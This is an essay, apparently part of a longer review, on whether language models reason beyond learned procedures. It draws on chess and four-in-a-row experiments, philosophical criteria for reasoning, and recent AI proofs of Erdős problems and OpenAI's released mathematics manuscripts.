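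The choice of training positions can matter more than a network's size. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a 25-million-parameter network on 13.3 million puzzle positions, each paired with its best move. On new checkmate puzzles, it found a correct move in 81.7% of positions. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on chess games and writing about chess, found one in 27.9%. A second version of the small network, trained on positions from full games, found one in 2.2% and made a legal move in only 28.3%.

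Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. The second version's failure is weak evidence for this, because it was trained on less than 1% as many positions as the successful version. Tang removed the test positions from the training puzzles, so the successful version was not simply recalling answers. It may have learned checkmate patterns that recur on many boards, much as a master does.

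Tang gives more direct evidence that language models are brittle. The number of moves until checkmate has no bearing on which moves are legal, but when the prompt also stated that number, the share of legal moves fell from 19.3% to 3.1% for one general model and rose from 5.5% to 20.0% for another of similar size.

### Language models on common and unfamiliar boards

Pleiss and colleagues tested general language models on 500 positions in each of three classes. The common positions each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. The near-common positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and none was in the database. For the unfamiliar positions, the researchers placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. They gave each model the position as a line of text and asked for the best move. The table shows how much average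 centipawn loss fell with each improvement.

| Change | Common | Near-common | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 71% | 35% | 9% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 70% | 11% | 6% |
| GPT-5 from minimal to moderate reasoning | 77% | 85% | 65% |

Without substantial reasoning, the GPT models' legal moves in unfamiliar positions were no better than random ones. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 12 centipawns per move in common positions and 299, about the value of a knight, in unfamiliar ones.

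The researchers suggest that chains of thought mainly amplify memorisation, partly because each 1,000 tokens of reasoning brought a smaller relative gain in less familiar positions. But the largest relative gain from reasoning came in near-common positions, which were absent from the database, and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves there. In absolute terms, reasoning helped most in unfamiliar positions, where it saved about 550 centipawns per move, compared with 40 in common ones. These results fit a model that can apply the rules step by step, but less reliably in unfamiliar positions.

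The unfamiliar positions may also be harder for any player. Leela made no illegal moves, but its average loss varied from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three classes.

Illegal moves are better evidence of a failure to generalise, because the rules are the same on every board. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning still made them in about 12% of unfamiliar positions. Most of these errors arose because the player was in check, meaning that an enemy piece was attacking the king and the player had to deal with the attack immediately. Random placement of the pieces left the player in check in 54% of unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of common ones. The model moved illegally in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions with a check and 0.9% of those without one.

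In one unfamiliar position, White was in check and needed to move the king. GPT-3.5 proposed a pawn promotion and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning proposed a knight capture, neither of which addressed the check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 identified the check and proposed a legal capture, but the move lost 992 centipawns.

Models from other companies showed the same pattern. At their lowest reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 51.6% of unfamiliar positions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 72.0%, while both did so in at most 2.2% of common ones. Claude's 72.0% includes many answers that reached a length limit. Excluding those answers lowers it to 54.3%.

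### Whether models use the moves they look ahead to

A chain of thought about a game often follows possible moves and replies, which together form a search tree. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these trees determine the move a model makes. They used four-in-a-row instead of chess, partly because models may remember a lot about chess. In their version, two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to line up four wins.

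The researchers had 27 models play one another and analysed 9,696 chains of thought from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. GPT-5 converted each chain into a tree, and its trees closely matched those made by a human annotator. The deepest line a model considered in a turn averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves. An earlier study had estimated 4 to 6 for people, with experts looking further ahead. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but depth made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the number of first moves.

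They then compared two rules for predicting a model's choice from its tree. Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5 points, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to −3. Move B leads to a position worth 2, which the best reply reduces to 1. A rule that uses the whole tree predicts B, while a shallow rule that scores only the position after the first move predicts A.

The shallow rule predicted choices better for every model with enough data. On turns where only one rule predicted the choice correctly, the shallow rule did so 1,236 times and the full rule 512 times. The earlier study had found that the rule with deeper search predicted people's moves better.

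Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had the models choose a move again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. When the researchers restored only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate effects, the choice changed in under 5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that the deeper lines usually had little effect on the choice. A restored paragraph that calls a move strong may contain a verdict the model reached by looking further ahead. The shallow rule also gives points for threats such as three in a row, so it captures some knowledge of what could happen next. The researchers warn that the human comparison is indirect, because they read the models' trees from text, while the earlier study inferred people's search from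 their moves. The analysis also left out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, whose full reasoning was not available.

### Training models to explain their moves

Chess players can usually give reasons for a move, and two recent projects trained language models to do the same. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash a chess engine's solutions to puzzles and asked it to write explanations as if it had found the solutions itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, C1-4B, on these explanations and then with reinforcement learning. C1-4B found the best first move in 48.1% of test puzzles, compared with 40.8% for Gemini 3 Flash without the solutions. GPT-5 solved 76.7% but wrote about 12,000 tokens per puzzle on average, compared with 178 for C1-4B.

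The skill did not carry over to whole games. C1-4B lost all 32 games that Bhaskar and colleagues had it play against chess engines of varying strength.

Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to the chess network Leela so that the language model could use Leela's internal states as it wrote. They first trained it to answer questions about the board, including what the board would look like up to eight moves later. The resulting model, QUEEN, then improved through repeated rounds of training. In each round, it suggested three moves and explained the position after each. Stockfish checked the moves for mistakes, another language model combined the explanations into one, and QUEEN trained on the result.

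After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median of 2730 for grandmasters in fast games on Lichess. This resembles proceduralization in people, because QUEEN learned to produce in one attempt what had taken several steps of analysis.

Much of the skill comes from Leela. In a test before the seven rounds, the language model avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles with Leela and 9.7% without it. QUEEN picked a different move from Leela in 53.8% of positions with several good options, so it does not simply copy Leela's choices. But this doesn't show that it chooses moves for the reasons it gives. Its explanations scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's for their use of chess concepts, though GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge.

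In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) reviewed 84 groups of chess studies and found that relatively few examined explicit planning or explanation. They caution that a strong move is not necessarily evidence of planning, and that a fluent explanation may have nothing to do with how the model chose the move.

### How far the parallel with masters goes

Language models most resemble human experts in the effect of familiarity. Like Chase and Simon's master, who relied on familiar chunks, they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. However, the master had to remember a position, while the models had to choose a move. Nobody has tested people on Pleiss and colleagues' positions, so we don't know how much worse a master's moves would become.

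The illegal moves that chess-playing models make do not fit the comparison with experts. A master facing an unfamiliar position may need more time and may choose a bad move, but should still notice a check. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which both experts and novices made errors less than 1% of the time when looking for a double check, even when letters replaced the usual piece symbols. In Saariluoma's experiments, masters could also follow games of random legal moves without seeing a board.

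Some of the models' errors may come from misreading the board, which they receive as a line of text. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by listing every piece and legal move in the prompt. GPT-5 then solved 95% of beginner puzzles but only 31% of expert ones, so reading the board was not its only difficulty.

The results on search also differ from what we know of masters, mainly in whether analysis affects the choice of move. Depth matters less, since De Groot found that the best players searched hardly deeper than weaker experts. A master who sees that a reply refutes an attractive move will normally reject the move, whereas the models in Chen and colleagues' study often wrote out replies that had little effect on what they played. That study used a different game, so it only suggests that language models have the same weakness in chess.

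Networks trained only on chess come closer to masters. Recognition trained on the results of search can support very strong play without explicit search. However, these networks may still compute some continuations internally, and they learn from hundreds of millions of positions, so their success does not show that human masters work the same way.

Newer language models have narrowed the gap in ordinary play. In Bhaskar and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol reached estimated ratings of 2201 and 2071 with high reasoning effort. Both ratings are still below the median of 2470 for FIDE Masters, a title two ranks below grandmaster, and each is based on only 32 games. Both models also predicted a full line of play without a mistake in about two-thirds of tactical puzzles, which is evidence that they can follow the consequences of a move. These tests used positions from normal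 games and puzzles, so they don't show whether the models would still overlook checks on random boards. They also don't measure whether the models choose a move because of the line they predict.

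## What reasoning beyond learned procedures would be

Experiments can test the claim that language models only retrieve learned procedures only if it specifies how general a procedure may be before using it stops counting as mere retrieval. If every use of something learned counts, the claim is trivially true. A physicist who recognises an energy problem and a network that finds a legal move on a strange board are then both retrieving. Even "try a step, check it, and go back if it fails" is a procedure that a person or a model can learn, and it covers almost everything that anyone has called reasoning. Counting only the recall of stored answers is just as unhelpful, because then neither a model that correctly adds two 20-digit numbers nor a pocket calculator is retrieving.

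### One puzzle with four routes to the answer

The task is to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each number once and any of the four arithmetic operations. The solution is 8 / (3 − 8/3). The bracket comes to 1/3, and 8 divided by 1/3 is 24.

Making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is a well-known puzzle, so a person or a model may remember the solution. Someone who has never seen it may know a trick from a similar puzzle. For example, 1, 3, 4 and 6 make 24 as 6 / (1 − 3/4). This has the form a / (b − c/d), and there are only six ways to put 3, 3, 8 and 8 into that form.

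A solver that doesn't know the trick can search through the possible expressions. With six different orders for the numbers, 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 choices of operations and five ways to place the brackets, there are 6 × 64 × 5 = 1,920 expressions. Only one of them equals 24, so a program that tried them in random order would need about 960 attempts on average to find it.

A solver may also devise a way to shorten the search. In most of the expressions, the last operation joins one number to a result made from the other three. If that last number is 8, the other three must make 16, 32, −16, 3, 192 or 1/3, because 16 + 8, 32 − 8, 8 − (−16), 3 × 8, 192 / 8 and 8 / (1/3) all equal 24. The solver can work out each combination of 3, 3 and 8 once and compare it with these six targets, instead of joining it to the other 8 in eight ways. If the solver uses the same shortcut when the last number is 3, and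 fully checks the expressions that split the numbers into two pairs, the search takes 576 calculations instead of 1,920. Working backward from a goal is an old method, so the solver would be constructing a procedure only if it had not already learned this one.

The written answer is the same in all four cases, but the stored material leaves the solver different amounts to work out. A remembered solution leaves nothing, the trick leaves six arrangements, and "try, check, go back" leaves 1,920 expressions. Saying that a model solved the puzzle by retrieving trial and error therefore explains very little of how it found the answer.

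The claim that the model retrieved the form a / (b − c/d) explains much more and is easy to test. A model that had only this form should solve 1, 3, 4 and 6 but fail on 3, 3, 7 and 7, which needs 7 × (3 + 3/7). The counts depend on how we list the options, so we can use them to compare explanations only roughly.

### A machine that only looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that no amount of correct behaviour is enough to establish intelligence. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence based on the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

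Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's replies are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would pass any test of up to an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking. He compared it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is only passing each one's moves to the other.

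Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. If he is right, test scores alone can't show whether a model reasons, which is a good reason to trace outputs to training documents and examine the network's internal processing.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimated that an hour's conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that a definition of intelligence fails if it is logically possible for an unintelligent system to satisfy it, even if nobody could build that system.

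Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts this point about logic but asks what a real machine could do. He assumes the universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, 80 orders of magnitude above his own estimate. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of plausible conversations roughly doubles with each character. A lookup table as large as the universe could therefore cover only about 670 characters of conversation, or less than a minute of speech. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowers the limit to about 27 seconds by allowing for the time signals take to cross the machine. By the same calculation, a machine a mile in radius that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre could keep up a conversation for less than six seconds.

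This reply does not answer Block's objection to the definition, but it matters more for language models, because they are real systems of limited size. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a simple example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't give 13 × 12. A model that keeps answering new questions must have something more compact than a table of answers.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a score for compactness. A table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂ m / (mb), which falls towards zero as the table grows. A 12 × 12 multiplication table with eight bits per entry would score about 0.006. A pocket calculator would score far higher than a table of the same sums, but nobody thinks a calculator devises procedures. We can therefore use compactness to distinguish procedures from stored answers, but not to determine where the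 procedures came from.

The size argument also does not rule out a mixture of the two. Block suggested that a machine with relatively few stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" might converse as well as most people do. In the arithmetic circuits of language models, Nikankin and colleagues found something closer to this than to a giant table.

### Search with verification

By Kambhampati's criterion, a reasoner works out where different steps would lead and discards those that fail. A program that goes through the 1,920 expressions meets this criterion fully. A person who remembers the solution doesn't meet it, and a person who knows the trick meets it only partly, by trying six arrangements.

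In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) also regard checking as the missing part. They discuss abduction, inferring a likely cause from its effects, and separate proposing explanations from testing them. In their view, language models only propose explanations. A model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning may suggest a weak battery or thick engine oil and then choose the battery, but Floridi and colleagues attribute that choice to how people usually end such explanations.

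They offer no evidence about the network's internal processing in this example. They also suggest that when models outperform people, it is because the models met many similar examples in training. This explanation could cover any success, but they limit it by predicting that a model may fail when a familiar problem changes slightly, while a person can adapt. Mirzadeh and colleagues' results with irrelevant details support that prediction, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's small loss on renamed planning problems counts against it. The claim that models don't check their work fits reasoning models less well than earlier ones, given the self-corrections that Kim and colleagues recorded.

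Search is also unnecessary for some good reasoning. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson gives the example of putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each. A person sees at once that this is impossible. Standard logic programs, given the problem as a long formula, try one arrangement after another, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

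*Reasoning is not search* makes a similar argument using an online chess game. The player needed a rook move that opened a line for the bishop without allowing White a defensive queen check. Only three moves qualified, and the player chose among them by looking for further constraints instead of searching a tree of moves. A commenter objected that ordinary chess programs also search very little when they consider good moves first. The author replied that programs still search far more than people, who find constraints specific to the position, and sometimes new ones. One player's account of one game is weak evidence, especially since people can't always report how they chose a move.

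Search with verification is a poor test of whether a solver can construct procedures, because a program can search exhaustively by following a textbook method, and someone who finds the right constraint may hardly need to search. It is a better test of whether a solver can cope when its stored procedures leave many options open.

### Learning a new skill from little experience

Chollet's criterion concerns how a system gets its procedures. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and treats skill at any one task as only the output of that process. The definition has four further terms:

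- The scope is the range of tasks over which we judge the system.
- Priors are what the system knows or has built in before it starts learning.
- Experience is the information it receives while learning.
- Generalization difficulty is how far the test situations go beyond what the system has been prepared for.

If two systems start with similar priors and get similar experience, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. Controlling for priors and experience matters because enough of either can produce high skill with almost no ability to generalise.

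In the 24 puzzle, players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. With numbers from 1 to 13, there are only 1,820 possible sets of four, so a system could play perfectly by storing an answer for each. Those answers would be useless if the target changed to 25. A system that saw five solved examples and could then solve puzzles with new numbers, a new target and a new operation would have acquired a much more general skill from much less experience.

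This comes close to what we mean by procedure construction, but it is hard to apply to a model trained on trillions of tokens. The model has learned very inefficiently if we count all of pretraining as experience, but it can look efficient if we treat pretraining as a prior and count only the examples in the prompt. For example, GPT-4 would then look efficient at learning base-9 addition from a few examples, although it already knew most of what it needed. A fair measurement would require a record of what the training data contained.

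The criterion also measures a system's performance over many tasks, so it is of little use for assessing how someone solves a single hard problem once. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, but accepts that doing so is a sign of intelligence.

### When no stored rule applies

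A system can often replace calculation with memory. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described a trade-off between the knowledge a system has stored in advance, which he called preparation, and the work it does when a problem arises, which he called deliberation. A player of the 24 game could memorize all the answers, memorize a few tricks and try a few arrangements, or memorize only the rules of arithmetic and search every time.

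*The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) follows Newell's work from early search programs to Soar, a computer model of the mind that switches between preparation and deliberation.

1. Stored rules suggest actions. If they settle on one action and Soar can carry it out, Soar does so without further search.
2. If the rules don't settle on an action, or Soar doesn't know how to carry it out, it has reached an impasse. As *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains, Soar then creates a substate, a separate workspace that records the reason for the impasse and links back to the original problem.
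3. Soar looks for an action within the substate. According to *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (2025), it can plan, search its memory of facts and past events, or interact with its surroundings.
4. When Soar finds an action, it compiles the processing that led there into a new rule and stores it. The substate disappears, and the new rule can prevent the same impasse next time.

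Soar's designers call the last step chunking, although a chunk in Soar is a rule rather than a group of remembered pieces, as it is in chess. *Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving* compares chunking to permanent caching, which means storing a result so that a program needn't compute it again. Kambhampati's phrase about compiling reasoning into retrieval describes much the same process. A solver may therefore deliberate over 3, 3, 8 and 8 on Monday and retrieve the solution on Tuesday, so the question of whether it reasoned must refer to a particular occasion.

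Soar always has some stored procedure, since it needs general methods to search within a substate. But impasses provide a usable line between general and specific procedures, because an impasse occurs when no stored rule is specific enough to determine the next step. On this view, reasoning beyond learned procedures means getting past an impasse. It counts as construction if the resulting rule also works for other problems, since a rule that fits only 3, 3, 8 and 8 would just be a stored answer.

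The line is harder to find in a language model than in Soar, which marks an impasse explicitly. A language model always produces probabilities for the next token, and nearly equal probabilities may mean that it has no rule for choosing a step, or only that several wordings are equally good. A new rule also stays only in the model's context unless later training stores it in the weights.

### Systematicity

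In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that some mental abilities come in groups. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They proposed that the mind combines separate representations according to their structure, so both sentences use the same parts and rules. They argued that the neural networks of the time did not explain why such abilities go together, because a network could learn one sentence without the other.

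A test of systematicity checks whether a model that solves one problem can also solve others with the same structure. By this standard, GPT-4's decoding of shift ciphers was unsystematic, because it worked only for the common shifts. The networks studied by Mészáros and colleagues did much better at combining the rules of chess in ways missing from their training.

A system can be perfectly systematic without constructing a new procedure. For example, column addition treats every pair of numbers the same way, and children learn it from a teacher. Systematicity helps distinguish a general procedure from a collection of special cases, so it tests whether a system can reuse and combine procedures.

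### Accepting a conclusion because of its premises

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. He regards this as a conscious and voluntary act, even though it is quick and takes little effort. On his account, a person infers only if they take the premises to support the conclusion and accept the conclusion for that reason. Philosophers call this requirement the Taking Condition.

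In the 24 puzzle, a person infers the answer from the working if they see that the bracket equals 1/3 and accept the answer because 8 divided by 1/3 is 24. Someone who remembers the solution and adds the working afterwards hasn't inferred it from that working, though they may write the same lines.

The Taking Condition is controversial even as an account of human reasoning. If taking premises to support a conclusion means applying a rule to them, applying the rule seems to require a further inference, and so on without end. Boghossian doubts that unconscious processes can solve this problem for the kind of reasoning he has in mind. Wright (2012) agrees that they can't if the condition holds, and concludes that we should drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't explain all the knowledge people gain by inference. *Inferential transitions*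 proposes a weaker requirement, that rules built into a system's architecture guide the change from one thought to the next.

No current experiment can show whether a model meets Boghossian's full condition, because that would require knowing whether it has beliefs and acts consciously. Researchers can test part of the condition by changing a written premise and seeing whether the conclusion changes to match. Zhao and colleagues' small models did badly on this part, since they gave the right answer even after writing wrong intermediate strings. Even perfect dependence wouldn't meet the full condition, because a calculator's output also depends on its input, and nobody thinks the calculator takes the input to support the output.

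### What experts do, and what would count as evidence

A test of reasoning is too strict for routine problems if most human experts would fail it in their ordinary work. A physicist who works forward through a familiar problem hardly searches and meets no impasse. Chess masters do search and check in difficult positions, but most of their first ideas come from recognition. Experts are fairly systematic within their own field. A chess master knows how a knight moves from any square. Experts can also usually give reasons for their conclusions, which is some evidence that they meet Boghossian's condition. They may have less to report when they are using a practised skill.

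An expert's ordinary work rarely shows whether they meet Chollet's criterion, because the work mostly uses skills they acquired years earlier. Experts construct new procedures mainly when conditions change, and Hatano and Inagaki's distinction between routine and adaptive experts implies that some are much better at this than others. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that a model doesn't reason just because it solves textbook problems with textbook methods.

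The table turns each criterion into observations that researchers could make of a model.

| Criterion | Would count for the model | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Search with verification | Changing the result of a check changes what the model tries next | The model gives the same answer whatever its checks find |
| Learning from little experience | A few examples of a new kind of puzzle are enough for it to solve others that look different | It needs thousands of examples, or succeeds only on close copies |
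| Getting past an impasse | It works at length on the first problem of a new kind, then solves later ones more directly | It gains nothing from the first solution when it meets the next problem |
| Systematicity | Success on one problem predicts success on rare problems with the same structure | Success depends on how common each version is in web text |
| Accepting conclusions because of premises | Altering a premise changes the conclusion to match | The conclusion stays the same after the premises for it have gone |

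On the first criterion, Chen and colleagues' four-in-a-row results count against the models they tested, whose deeper analysis rarely affected the move.

The observations about new kinds of problem depend on the problems being new to the model. The 24 puzzle can't be assumed to be new, since its solution and the usual tricks are on the web. A researcher could invent an operation, keep its definition private until the test, and choose targets that the usual tricks can't reach. The model would still have general methods such as working backward, so even a perfect score would show only that it had constructed the rules specific to the new operation. Problems that mathematicians have failed to solve set a higher standard, because mathematicians have already tried the known general methods on them.

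## Evidence from problems without a known solution

A model that solves an open problem can't have recalled the answer, but it may have reused or combined known methods. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method.

It can also be hard to know whether a problem is unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found solutions already in print. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, had marked them as open because he didn't know of the papers that solved them.

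### Sixty-eight open problems

For a more careful test, Bloom worked with Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. He chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each of which he thought would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

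The model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A Lean check removes the need to trust the model, but SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Lean also makes the test harder, because a model could find a correct argument and still score nothing if it can't write the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean.

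A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, and its total rose to five. Three of the five concern graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them.

| Problem | Subject | Outcome | Successful attempts |
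|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Colouring graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many lines | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | How many lines a graph can have without a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 |

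Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the number solved by anyone had reached 17 by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

Astra can't have learned these five answers in training, because the latest published training cutoff among the models Epoch AI had tested was June 2026, before any of the solutions existed. Astra's four proofs for problem 126 seem to use three different arguments, which give bounds of different strengths. This suggests it was assembling arguments from general techniques instead of repeating one stored argument, though Adamczewski and Bloom looked at the proofs only superficially.

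### A proof with four known sources

Problem 571 concerns the maximum number of lines a graph with n points can have without containing a given pattern. This maximum grows in proportion to n for some patterns and like n^(3/2) for others. Erdős and Miklós Simonovits asked whether every fraction from 1 to 2 is the exponent for some pattern.

Conlon, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *A proof of the rational exponents conjecture*, explain how Astra's proof builds on earlier work. They identify four main sources:

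- a lower bound that Boris Bukh and David Conlon had already proved
- a result by Erdős and Simonovits that produces new exponents from old ones
- an unproved conjecture about what happens to the exponent when a point is added in the middle of every line
- a technique by Conlon, Janzer and Lee for controlling the number of short paths between two points.

The main new step starts with a pattern whose points form two groups, with lines only between the groups. It replaces each line with a path of k lines and adds two points, one joined to everything in the first group and the other to everything in the second. If the old pattern had exponent β, the new one has an exponent of at most

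1 + 1/(k + 2 − β).

With β = 1 and k = 1, the step gives 3/2. Using the step again with k = 2 gives 1 + 1/2.5, or 7/5. With the right choices of k, the step reaches every fraction from 1 up to 2, and Bukh and Conlon's bound shows that the exponents for suitable patterns are no smaller than these fractions.

Conlon and colleagues' version of the proof closely follows an argument by Conlon, Janzer and Lee that added one extra point instead of two. This similarity is strong evidence for procedure composition. Conlon and colleagues trace the proof partly to their own work, but they give enough detail for other specialists to check the connection.

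But the combination wasn't routine. Several of these authors had published partial results on the conjecture using the same tools, without finding this combination. Procedure construction, as defined earlier, excludes only routine combinations of known methods, so this could count as construction, though a strict reader could call it composition.

### A proof that surprised specialists

Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture, from the 1960s, that a graph contains every tree with k points if its points have more than k − 2 lines each on average. A tree is a connected graph without loops. Four mathematicians had announced a long proof for large trees but never published it.

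Astra's proof is short. Riordan and Scott (2026), in *A short proof of the Erdős–Sós Conjecture*, simplify it as follows.

1. Put the points of the graph in random order. Take a tree with t points and choose one of them as its root.
2. Look at the lines from the first point in the order. Call a line "jumping" if a copy of the tree, with its root at the first point, fits entirely among the points that come before the line's other end.
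3. If each point has d lines on average, the expected number of jumping lines is at least d − t + 1. For a tree with one point, every line from the first point is jumping, so the expected number is d. Riordan and Scott then build up larger trees and show, by rearranging the order, that each extra point reduces the expected number by at most one.
4. To find a tree with k points, remove one of its end points and root the rest at the point it was attached to. This leaves t = k − 1, so if d is greater than k − 2, the expected number of jumping lines is above zero. At least one order must then have a jumping line, which supplies the missing end point.

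For example, if d = 2.5 and k = 4, the smaller tree has three points and the expected number of jumping lines is at least 0.5. The graph must therefore contain every tree with four points.

Riordan and Scott call Astra's argument "very ingenious and surprising". With only minor changes, they used it to prove a related conjecture about graphs whose lines have directions. Frederickson (2026), in *Erdős-Sós via random cyclic orderings*, reports that Astra also proved a generalisation in which each line can join more than two points. Astra therefore seems to have met one of the criteria for construction, which was to get past an impasse with a method that also solves other problems.

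The proof in *The Erdős–Sós Theorem* (Wood, 2026) is the best candidate for procedure construction among the five, but it isn't conclusive. It uses only induction and careful counting of orderings, which are standard tools. The original part is the choice of what to count. The proof surprised specialists in graph theory, but a similar choice might still appear in another field's literature under a different name.

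### Finding the right statement

*Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) gives mixed evidence about whether Astra can choose what to prove, which can be harder than proving it. According to the paper, Astra both stated and proved one of the lemmas. But when the author asked it for lower bounds on a quantity in the problem, Astra didn't find the one that had led the author to the main theorem. It could prove that bound once it had the statement.

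A disproof may need less insight than a proof because one counterexample is enough, and a model can generate candidates and check them. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026), published under the name Count Ex Machina, lists ten notable conjectures that AI systems reportedly disproved that year. One disproof is allegedly invalid because the system used an object that the conjecture excludes.

Some counterexamples and proofs use methods that are new to a subject. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved an Erdős problem from a single prompt, apparently with "a totally new method for problems of this kind". But a method that is new to one kind of problem can be familiar elsewhere, and applying it is then reuse or composition. Many earlier AI solutions were less original than they had seemed, according to the same article.

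### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unnamed, unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. Most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

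About 300 of the results have Lean proofs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. OpenAI accepts that the others may contain errors, and it has already corrected or withdrawn some papers. Researchers also found that other people had already proved some of the results. The model could therefore have recalled some answers from its training data, especially as outsiders don't know when that data ends.

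The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The manuscript claims that the function has no zeros whose real part is greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, would lower that limit to 1/2. In Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a person who proved the 7/8 limit would receive "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". His remark is about the result's importance and isn't evidence of whether its method is new.

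This proof is also an exception to OpenAI's usual procedure. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that people edited the write-up for readability, and that OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance they contained.

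Many papers are so hard to read that no one can judge their ideas yet. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found one so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. A Lean proof of that paper's result would show that it is true, but specialists would still have to work out which parts of the argument were new.

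### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize Problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. In October, Information Age still called the result a claimed solution. It reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the same problem, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes a weaker claim, that the model may have drawn on one academic's unpublished work. OpenAI denies it.

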